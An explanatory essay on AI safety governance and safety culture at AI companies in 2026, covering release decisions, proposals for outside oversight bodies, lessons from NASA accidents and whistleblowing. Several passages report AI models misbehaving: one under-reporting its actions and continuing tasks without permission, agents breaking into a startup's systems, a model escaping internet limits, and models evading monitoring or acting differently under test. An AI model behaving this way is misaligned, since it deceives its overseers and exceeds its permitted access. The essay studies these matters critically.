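OpenAI continued to act on warnings after the team had gone. In August, it kept many Astra projects on hold until their computing environments met stricter standards. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, says in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that researchers had to meet the new requirements before proceeding, however long that took. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether the tests themselves became better or worse.

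### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it was more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns OpenAI's researchers had raised.

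The problem was the model's behaviour, whereas OpenAI's capability thresholds concern what a model can do. But under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can also count a model's good behaviour as a safeguard. If a model with dangerous abilities becomes more deceptive, that safeguard weakens, and the Safety Advisory Group would have grounds to advise against release. It is not publicly known whether the group did so, or who made the final decision.

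The episode shows that researchers' concerns can stop a planned release at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if safety and profit conflicted, because commercial reasons alone might well have led to the same decision. On CNBC, Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. OpenAI also hoped to train future models from the same base, which would preserve some of its investment.

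In February 2025, safety staff at Anthropic warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Amodei postponed the launch, although competitors were preparing their own models and he was completing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

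The delay lasted only a week, and the reassuring result meant that Amodei did not have to make a more expensive choice. In 2022 he gave up more by holding back the first version of Claude for further testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut", since a race to build more powerful models began anyway.

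In both cases, the outcome depended on Amodei's judgement. Staff could warn him, but these accounts contain no evidence that they could have stopped him. A chief executive with less patience or money could have launched on schedule despite the same warning.

### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and its models' alignment, and was not responding to a particular incident. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He promised a longer delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

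Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic backed the announcement by moving dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and that it was moving more than 100 others. The company had also begun to require that its most sensitive models run on computers that few people can access.

Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models because they did not meet its standards, and had limited internal use of one model while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. The limit on internal use is significant because no customer or competitor would have noticed if staff had kept using the model.

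Amodei also announced an experiment with a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff may still use it for safety and security research if the company has judged it safe for internal use. The wait gives people time to study a model before using it to build its successor. Without the wait, each model could speed up work on the next until people no longer had time to understand what they were building.

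The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once this process takes off. On that assumption, the waits would add

6 × 14 = 84 days

in total. Amodei himself proposes that the law should require 60 to 90 days, which would add between 360 and 540 days over six generations. He describes Anthropic's shorter wait as "a first small step".

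Its value also depends on Anthropic's own decisions about whether a model advances the frontier and which research counts as improving future models. For example, an engineer who uses a new model to speed up the company's software tools might indirectly speed up work on the next model. Anthropic can also end the experiment at any time. The training delay has the same weakness, because the company will judge in January whether its own progress is sufficient.

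Public promises have some force, since employees, customers and journalists will notice if Anthropic breaks them. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. But one day's trading is poor evidence of how shareholders would react to a year-long delay, particularly if a competitor took the lead.

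### The case for an outside body with binding powers

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos argue that AI companies should give some decisions to people they do not control. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta launched to review its decisions about what people may post on its platforms. Meta must obey the Board's rulings on whether particular posts stay up. By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 policy recommendations. Meta may reject the recommendations but, by the Board's count, has adopted about 75% of them at least in part.

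Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to create bodies that rule on specific questions and publish their reasons. A company would have to fund such a body irrevocably, so that it could not punish an unwelcome decision by withdrawing the money. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody could remove them without good cause. They would come from many parts of the world and apply standards that the company could not change for its own convenience. The proposal would fix the weakness in OpenAI's decision chain, where the person who receives the advice also appoints the advisers.

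An outside body could help even if it made many mistakes, provided that it made different ones from the company. In the earlier example of a five-person panel whose members shared a source of error, a majority vote released 5.1% of unsafe models. Suppose that an outside body with a veto independently misses one unsafe model in five. The proportion that gets through both is

0.051 × 0.2 = 0.0102, or about 1%.

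But if the outside body relies on the same misleading test report as the panel, it will miss nearly all the models the panel missed, and the figure will stay close to 5%.

One objection to an outside body is that it would be slow. The Oversight Board normally allows up to 90 days for a case, about twice as long as the delay that Amodei calls substantial. A similar body would be too slow for emergencies, such as a model attacking another company's servers. Release decisions are easier to schedule, and developers already test models for weeks beforehand. A sensible division would let staff on call stop a model and require the outside body's consent only for the most dangerous releases, with a deadline for its decision. The company would also have to give the body its evidence early enough, or the deadline would favour the company.

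Expertise is a harder problem. A lawyer can read a disputed post and form a view, but judging a model's ability to design a pathogen takes specialists, computing power and access to the model. Yoshino and Lemos point out that the Oversight Board can use international human rights law as an outside standard. AI developers have no standard as well established and are improvising, as Toner observes in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latest models, citing safety concerns*.

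The body could hire its own testers, or use the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. Amodei proposed in September that such evaluators should have continuous access like that of employees, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*. But thezvi finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not granted this in full, partly to protect their intellectual property. Without such access, the body would depend on the company for the information it needs to decide when to use its veto.

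Critics can also question the body's legitimacy. Its members would make decisions that affect the whole world without being elected, in a role designed by a company. The company would also decide which questions to put to them, and could leave out important ones. When Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme in January 2025, its Oversight Board could only criticise the haste of the change, because the Board's binding powers cover individual posts. An AI developer could similarly let an outside body rule on public releases while keeping decisions about internal deployment to itself.

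Yoshino and Lemos have a stake in the arrangement they recommend, though they admit the Board is far from perfect. They accept that legislation is necessary but think it is too slow to be enough on its own. Toner thinks governments should at least certify outside auditors, because auditors working under voluntary arrangements depend partly on the company's goodwill. Amodei goes further and wants the authorities to be able to block dangerous models. An authority that answers to elected politicians would have a stronger claim to decide for the public, but it would need the same technical knowledge and access to the models.

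## What safety culture is and whether it reduces accidents

Rules about who may stop or release a model are effective only if people who notice a problem report it and the people in charge listen. Whether they do depends largely on the organisation's safety culture.

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster but did not define it until the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). That report defines it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues at nuclear plants receive "the attention warranted by their significance". By 2016 the IAEA had widened the definition beyond nuclear plants, according to ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019). Other industries use looser definitions.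 *What is safety culture?*, published by Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, lists several, including "the way we do things around here", and finds that no definition is universal.

The IAEA's group divided safety culture into two parts: the framework that managers provide, such as money, training and clear responsibilities, and the way staff respond to it. The group expected everyone in the industry to reply that they already did all this, so it added an appendix of questions that organisations could use to examine themselves. It also warned that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. An engineer can complete every item on a pre-release checklist without asking why one test result is much better than last month's.

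### Culture, climate and written policy

A company's written safety policy may have little to do with how its staff behave. The psychologist Edgar Schein, whom the website *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes, advises investigators to look for conflicts between what an organisation says and what it does, and then to find out what drives the behaviour. If the policy puts safety first but the company promotes only people who ship on time, staff will learn more about the company's priorities from the promotions than from the policy.

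Safety climate is what employees currently think of their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. Researchers measure it by surveying employees on, for example, whether managers care about safety or whether deadlines lead to shortcuts. Safety culture includes assumptions that people may not be aware of, so it is much harder to measure, and most of the statistical evidence is about climate.

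Researchers don't agree on what a safety climate survey should ask. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, examined 29 questionnaires with between 3 and 69 questions each. Many included material that the team considered irrelevant, and half of those asked how dangerous the job was. A roofer may call her job dangerous however well her employer manages it, so her answer partly reflects the hazards of roofing itself.

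### How reporting starts and stops

In a 1997 book, James Reason, who developed the Swiss cheese model, described four components of a safety culture:

- In a reporting culture, people report errors and near misses, including their own.
- In a just culture, everyone knows where the line lies between honest mistakes, which go unpunished, and reckless acts, which do not. Reason opposed a complete amnesty because staff would see colleagues get away with recklessness.
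- In a flexible culture, control passes in an emergency to whoever knows most about the problem, as it does on aircraft carriers.
- In a learning culture, the organisation draws the right conclusions from reports and makes the changes they call for.

The components depend on one another. Suppose an engineer sees an AI agent ask for a password that its task doesn't require. She has to recognise that this is odd, which is difficult if she sees odd behaviour every day. She may then hesitate to report it, because her manager might blame her for setting up the test badly, or the report might delay a launch and lead to nothing. If she does report it and someone investigates, tells her the result and thanks her, she and any colleagues who hear about it will be more willing to report the next anomaly. If nobody replies, they will conclude that reporting is a waste of time.

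A simple model shows how quickly silence can spread. Suppose that staff notice 100 anomalies a year and report 80 of them at first. Answered reports leave people as willing to report as before, while unanswered ones make them half as willing. If managers answer half of the reports, the number falls by a quarter each year:

80 → 60 → 45 → 34.

If managers answer 90% of reports, staff still report 69 anomalies after three years. Managers who see the number of reports fall from 80 to 34 may conclude that the company has become safer, although staff notice as many anomalies as before.

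### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The rubber O-rings that should have sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had let hot gas escape. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, although the design allowed for no damage. Each time, they studied the problem and judged the remaining safety margin acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised waiting for warmer weather because cold O-rings seal badly, but they could not prove that the joint would fail. NASA managers disputed their evidence, and Thiokol's own managers overruled them.

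The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the process behind this decision the "normalisation of deviance". *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* summarises it as people at NASA gradually redefining anomalies as normal. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the causes Vaughan identified in her 1996 book were production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture. She also describes "structural secrecy", in which information gets lost between the layers of an organisation. A manager several levels up may learn that engineers have accepted a risk, but not how unsure they were.

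Vaughan found that the people who approved the Challenger launch had largely followed NASA's rules, and that each decision differed only slightly from the one before. This is more worrying than if the managers had been reckless, because an inspector looking for broken rules would have found little to object to.

NASA also had weaker evidence of safety than its record seemed to provide. Before Challenger, the shuttle had completed 24 flights without losing a crew. If the chance of disaster had been 1 in 10 on every flight, a run of 24 successes would still have had a probability of

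0.9²⁴ = 0.08, or 8%.

The shuttle eventually lost 2 of its 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. At that rate, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row is 70%. A run of successes can therefore make a serious danger look minor, particularly to people who want to keep flying.

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam fell from the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven people on board. Foam had struck shuttles many times before. NASA's design requirements did not allow this, but NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a "pattern of acceptance" throughout the organisation that engineering evidence did not adequately support. Safety staff, whose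 job was to challenge such decisions, had stayed silent.

The resemblance between the Challenger and Columbia accidents is strong evidence that NASA had not fixed the underlying problem. It is not fully independent support for Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the Columbia investigation and largely wrote the chapter of its report that compares the accidents. However, she reports that the investigators had begun noticing parallels within weeks of starting work.

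The Board expected resistance to its recommendations within NASA. It warned that without fundamental changes "the scene is set for another accident", according to AP's *NASA culture at fault*. The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, and all its crews returned safely. NASA may have improved, but even at the old rate of loss, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about 72%.

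Normalisation of deviance is also much easier to identify after a disaster, because engineers often study an anomaly and correctly conclude that it is harmless. To tell sound judgement from normalised deviance, an organisation can write down in advance what result would make it stop, and require new evidence before anyone relaxes that limit. If the organisation relaxes the limit every time a result exceeds it, it is probably normalising deviance.

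### Can good management prevent disasters?

In the 1980s researchers began studying organisations that seemed to avoid disasters despite dangerous work, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants. They called them high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe reduced their habits to five principles in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001):

- Preoccupation with failure means treating small errors as signs that something larger may be wrong.
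- Reluctance to simplify means looking for several explanations of an event instead of settling on the most convenient.
- Sensitivity to operations means that leaders know what is happening in the work itself, and not only what the plan says.
- Commitment to resilience means preparing to contain and recover from errors that nobody prevented.
- Deference to expertise means letting the person who knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank.

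Deference to expertise can go wrong if people confuse expertise with seniority. In several air crashes, junior crew members noticed the captain's mistake but were too timid to point it out. Airlines now train crews to challenge captains, who are usually the most experienced people in the cockpit but may have missed something a colleague has seen.

Charles Perrow, who doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once, was more pessimistic and held that complex, tightly coupled systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of dangerous near misses, some of which safety measures had helped to cause, although the weapons had looked like a success for high reliability because nobody had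 started a nuclear war by accident. In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland while keeping watch over a radar station there, as a backup in case the station's communications failed. If a bomb had exploded, it could have destroyed the station and looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

Sagan also found that organisations often learned little from such events, because those involved had reasons to hide mistakes or blame someone else. His findings undermine the idea that a clean record proves good management. Management may still make a difference, since people prevented each of these near misses from becoming a nuclear war, perhaps with some luck. Perrow's claim that accidents will eventually happen is hard to disprove because it doesn't specify when.

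Both sides can be partly right. Suppose that a system has a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39, or 39%.

If better management halves the annual risk, the figure falls to 22%. That is a large benefit, but a 22% chance of an irreversible catastrophe may still be a good reason not to build the system.

### What surveys show about climate and injuries

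In meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, workplaces with a better safety climate have fewer injuries. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) drew on 90 studies from industries including steel, health care and construction. Beus and colleagues separated studies that measured climate before injuries from those that measured it afterwards.

| What researchers compared | Samples | Correlation |
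|---|---|---|
| One worker's view of the climate and that worker's accidents (Christian and colleagues) | 27 | −0.14 |
| A group's shared view and the group's accidents (Christian and colleagues) | 13 | −0.39 |
| A group's shared view and its later injuries (Beus and colleagues) | 11 | −0.24 |
| A group's injuries and its later view of the climate (Beus and colleagues) | 10 | −0.29 |
| One worker's injuries and that worker's later view (Beus and colleagues) | 32 | −0.16 |

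A correlation of −0.24 between safety climate and later injuries is modest. If both measures followed a bell curve across a group of workplaces, about 58% of those in the worse half for climate would also be in the worse half for injuries, compared with 42% of those in the better half for climate.

The relationship also runs in both directions. Injuries predicted later climate slightly better than climate predicted later injuries, although Beus and colleagues call the difference very small. People who see a colleague get hurt think less of their employer's commitment to safety. Most studies in the older meta-analysis measured climate and accidents at the same time, often by asking workers about past accidents. Part of the −0.39 may therefore reflect the effect of accidents on workers' opinions.

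Even the studies that measured safety climate before the injuries occurred do not prove that it prevents them. A company short of money might neglect both its machines and its staff's trust, and poor climate scores would then predict injuries without the climate having caused them. Results also vary widely between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between climate and later injuries could lie anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, so in some workplaces a better climate may go with slightly more injuries.

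Employees' perception of management's commitment to safety was the most consistent predictor of later injuries, with a correlation of −0.30. Better ratings for safety procedures were not reliably associated with fewer injuries. This contrast fits Schein's advice to look beyond written policy, but only four samples measured ratings for safety procedures, which is too few to settle the matter.

Self-reports could also exaggerate the correlation, because a worker in a bad mood may both criticise her managers and remember more accidents. However, Christian and colleagues found somewhat stronger correlations when accident figures came from medical or official records, so this bias probably doesn't explain the result.

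Under-reporting may hide some of the benefit of a good climate. Beus and colleagues cite an American government audit which suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. A company whose staff are afraid to report injuries will look safer than it is. If its culture improves, its recorded injuries may rise at first.

### What happens when organisations try to improve

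Experiments and other intervention studies are better evidence of cause and effect. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 of them, published up to July 2015. Only 16 were randomised trials. Another 30 compared workplaces with and without the intervention, before and after it was introduced, and 54 took repeated measurements over time. The reviewers rated about a third of the studies as high quality.

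Programmes to improve safety climate, for example by training leaders to talk about safety, had modest effects over short periods. Limited evidence suggested that more intensive counselling had a strong effect over a longer period. Measures aimed at a whole group or organisation worked better than those aimed at individuals. Training alone did little to prevent accidents. A separate meta-analysis, *The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes*, helps explain why. It found that training raised workers' knowledge of safety by 0.87 standard deviations but their voluntary participation in safety activities by only 0.25.

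Engineering controls, such as machine guards, prevented more injuries than any other approach, especially when they worked without anyone deciding to use them. Culture still matters, because managers must agree to buy the guard and workers must leave it in place when it slows them down. But an organisation that can remove a hazard should do so before trying to change attitudes towards it.

Hospitals have tried to copy high-reliability organisations since the 2000s. Genesis Health System, an American hospital group, reported that its rate of serious safety events fell to zero over about nine years. It counted an event as serious if care departed from the accepted standard, the error reached a patient, and it caused more than minor temporary harm. However, someone has to decide whether each case departed from the standard, and that judgement can become more lenient when managers want the number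 to fall. Errors outside this definition may also have continued.

Before-and-after figures can show a large improvement by chance alone. Suppose a hospital averages 10 serious events a year. Random variation will produce 16 or more in about one year in 20. If managers start a safety programme after a year with 16 events and there are 10 the next year, events will have fallen by 38% even if the programme did nothing. Hospitals are most likely to start such programmes after a bad year, so a fair test must compare them with similar hospitals that did not start one.

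### From injuries to catastrophes

Most of this evidence concerns falls, cuts and burns, which happen often enough to count. Disasters may have different causes, such as corroded pipes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, later concluded that BP had mistaken its improving record on personal injuries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

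No organisation has enough disasters of its own to measure whether a better culture prevents them. If an AI company goes five years without a catastrophe, all it can conclude with 95% confidence is that its annual risk is below about 45%. Its risk could halve or double without changing that record. The company therefore has to rely on near misses and other early signs, but it cannot directly measure how these are linked to catastrophe either.

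### What carries over to AI development

David Manheim, who studies risks from AI, argues that the AI industry lacks much of what sustains safety culture elsewhere. Other industries build safety culture around routines, such as pilots' preflight checklists and regular emergency drills. Many AI risks don't yet have a known procedure that staff could practise. The technology also changes quickly, so past failures reveal only some of the ways the next system could fail.

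Pilots also share their passengers' danger, whereas an AI accident may harm strangers years later. Some AI researchers fear a catastrophe that would kill them too, but their colleagues may consider the idea absurd. Manheim sees this lack of agreement about risk as an obstacle in itself. He adds that AI companies inherited habits from universities, where few researchers had to worry that their work was dangerous, and from start-ups, which prize speed. Such habits are hard to change once established.

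Manheim made this argument in 2023, and events have since weakened part of it. AI agents have broken into real companies' systems, so developers now have many near misses to study and no longer need to imagine every failure. Some of their work, such as answering an alert or stopping a job, has become routine enough for drills. Developers also get quick feedback when an agent leaves its test environment, as power plant operators do when a valve is faulty. Reason's four components should carry over well to this kind of work.

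They carry over less well where feedback is slow or misleading. A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, and help it gives with a biological weapon may do no visible harm for years. Staff who report a vague suspicion about such a model may never learn whether they were right. Managers can still explain what they did about the report, but they can't confirm whether the suspicion was correct, which is what would teach people which suspicions to take seriously.

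Speed is another difficulty, because the improvement that Genesis reported took most of a decade, while AI developers replace their leading models within months. Beus and colleagues found that climate surveys predict injuries less well over longer periods. A developer that hires quickly and changes its products several times a year would have to repeat its surveys often.

Manheim suggests three partial substitutes for routine: analysing risks in advance, red teaming and audits. A successful red-team attack gives staff a concrete failure to examine without anyone getting hurt. But he warns that where people don't care about safety, these measures become box-ticking, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Borrowed practices can even do harm. If a developer copies an aviation checklist that doesn't fit research, staff will learn to skip steps, and ignoring safety rules will start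 to seem normal. A developer can check for this by counting how often its reviews and drills have changed a decision. If they never have, the reviews may come too late to matter, or staff may treat them as a formality.

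## Safety culture inside AI companies

In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's culture was broken. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He argued that the industry had to look beyond rules and laws to its culture. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he believes AI companies should run like nuclear power plants.

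### Robinson's criticism and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI usually releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response, an approach it calls iterative deployment. In Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson argues that this kind of trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He points to two incidents that OpenAI reported. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company improved its security, but in September another model still got past the limits on its internet access. He warns that if a later failure meant permanently losing control of an AI system, the company might have no chance to learn from it.

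Trial and error stops working when the possible harm from a failure grows faster than the chance of failure falls. Suppose a company learns enough from each failure to halve the chance of a failure with its next model. If the next model can do twice as much harm, the expected harm stays the same. If it can do three times as much, expected harm rises by half with every model (0.5 × 3 = 1.5), even though failures are becoming rarer. Robinson in effect claims that the possible harm is now growing faster than companies learn. Nobody has measured either rate, but the harm from one failure has clearly grown since the time when chatbots could only produce offensive text.

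Robinson also thinks that AI companies lack the right people. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he never, as far as he knows, met a colleague who had worked on aircraft or nuclear reactor safety. He wants companies to use such expertise and to build in enough redundancy that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He also wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wants it before companies create much more capable models. An engineer from a nuclear plant could probably have helped OpenAI in September, when a training run continued for hours after a monitor raised the alarm, but she would know no better than anyone else how to give a model good intentions.

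OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. It also said that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It has done both, but the September pause followed an incident, the pattern Robinson criticises. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for OpenAI, because its researchers found the problem before the public had the model. In the replies quoted by Mint and People Matters, OpenAI does not dispute Robinson's claim about missing expertise, although it could have weakened the claim by naming one suitable employee.

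Joshua Achiam, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct". He was freer to say so than most because, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026), he had announced in July that he was leaving after almost nine years. But Achiam thinks the industry's practices worked for the models of 2025 and have only recently become inadequate. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in thezvi that companies should have prepared earlier, and that even the culture Robinson wants would not be enough for AI systems smarter than people.

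OpenAI's management has confirmed part of what Robinson says about speed. In a July memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the company was training models much faster and had greatly shortened its release cycles. Chen, who was moving the safety teams under the head of research and safety, wrote that this made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought that he should have stayed and fought for change but that the pace made this next to impossible.

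Complaints that AI companies neglect safety culture predate the incidents of 2026. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning future AI systems, said when he resigned in 2024 that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that his team struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total.

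### The dispute over iterative deployment

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI until 2024, responded to Robinson's essay by saying he regretted helping spread the idea of iterative deployment. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon told him not to regret it, calling the approach a massive success and arguing that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned this thanks to iterative deployment.

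Brundage answered that people use the term for different things and that it ended up "giving license to sloppiness". He doesn't object to a company getting some experience of real use, since some problems show up only there, but he does object to releasing products with known flaws when this speeds up sales without teaching the company anything.

His distinction suggests that when a released model causes harm, investigators should ask whether the developer knew about the flaw beforehand and, if so, what it expected to learn by releasing the model anyway. This test may apply to OpenAI's flagship model, Astra. In questions to the company, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) stated that OpenAI had acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor and more prone to evading monitoring, and asked why the company had deployed it. OpenAI might answer that its other safeguards made up for this weakness,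 but it could not say that it discovered the weakness only after release.

The July breach supports roon's view less than it might seem to, because it happened in an internal test and OpenAI did not learn of it through a public release. But the breach also shows that delaying releases is not enough for a company to avoid learning by failure, since its own research can fail too.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

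Mowshowitz says Anthropic has worked hard to build a safety culture, and he finds more understanding and responsibility among its technical staff than at other AI companies. But he has also met people there who expect to muddle through because Anthropic is better run than its rivals, and who think all the problems are ordinary ones. Anthropic described its own July incidents as close to an operational failure, which could reflect this attitude but could also be correct.

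Some of Anthropic's staff have left in protest. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, resigned in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". In September another researcher, Jacob Coxon, said that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build more powerful models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Coxon's warning is about the whole industry, so it is little evidence of how Anthropic's managers respond to a worrying test result.

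Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises Anthropic for privately promoting a draft federal law that would have made it very hard for governments to halt dangerous AI work. The secrecy matters for safety culture because staff can't object to a plan they don't know about. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, but blamed poor communication.

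Evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta is thinner, and most of it has little to do with dangerous models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes an AI engineer who alleges that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account. In another case, a British judge rejected a sales employee's claim that Google had punished her for reporting a manager's misconduct.

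At Meta's request, an arbitrator barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir, which criticises the company. She had signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise Meta, when she left, and each breach could cost her $50,000. Her case did not concern AI safety, but it could discourage Meta researchers from speaking out about a model that worries them.

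### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblowing. It also sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence. A company's overall score is the average of its six area grades, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

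The table shows the results for the same five companies as the earlier comparison of decision chains. For the last column, the institute's own staff scored each whistleblowing policy on 29 points.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | 5.4 |
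| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C− | 5.6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | 4.7 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | 1.0 |

The other four companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) scored 0.5 or less for their whistleblowing policies. The institute gives no points where it finds no information, so a low score can mean that a company's policy is bad or that it isn't public.

Meta's conduct differed widely from its whistleblowing policy. Meta scored only one point below Anthropic on whistleblowing, but the reviewers marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies.

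The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it, and that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture. With only seven reviewers and no fixed weights, small differences such as the one between OpenAI and Google DeepMind mean little. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence, so the index partly measures cooperation and agreement with a policy position. The index uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the breach of Hugging Face.

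### How staff can raise a concern

An engineer who notices a danger will usually tell her manager first. This is the fastest route, because the manager may understand the problem and fix it the same day. But he may have a launch to deliver, or lack the authority to delay one. He also influences her pay and promotion, so she may not want to keep raising the problem.

An anonymous channel reduces that risk. The index gives Anthropic full marks for a channel that lets investigators question an anonymous reporter, and gives OpenAI, Google and Meta none. OpenAI gets full marks for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months, while Anthropic gets none. A company could easily do both. Even with an anonymous channel, if only four people have seen a test result, their manager can probably guess who reported it. None of the nine companies commits to checking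 whether a reporter suffers retaliation in the year after an investigation.

The board can overrule managers, but staff may get into trouble for approaching it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said that HR officially warned him for sending directors a memo about weak security, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. In April 2024 OpenAI fired him over an alleged leak, which he disputed. Transformer, citing the Washington Post, reports that the law firm investigating Sam Altman's dismissal gave employees no way to share information confidentially.

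According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of California's Senate Bill 53, a developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law itself. The developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made a report. These protections may not cover a researcher who only suspects that a new kind of model will be hard to control, because the researcher may not be able to show a specific danger. The summary also mentions no protection for someone who takes a concern to a journalist or an outside scientist.

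Going public is the riskiest route for the employee. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. OpenAI was then in a public dispute over non-disparagement terms and clauses that could let it take back former employees' shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched AI governance at OpenAI, said he gave up his shares so he could criticise the company.

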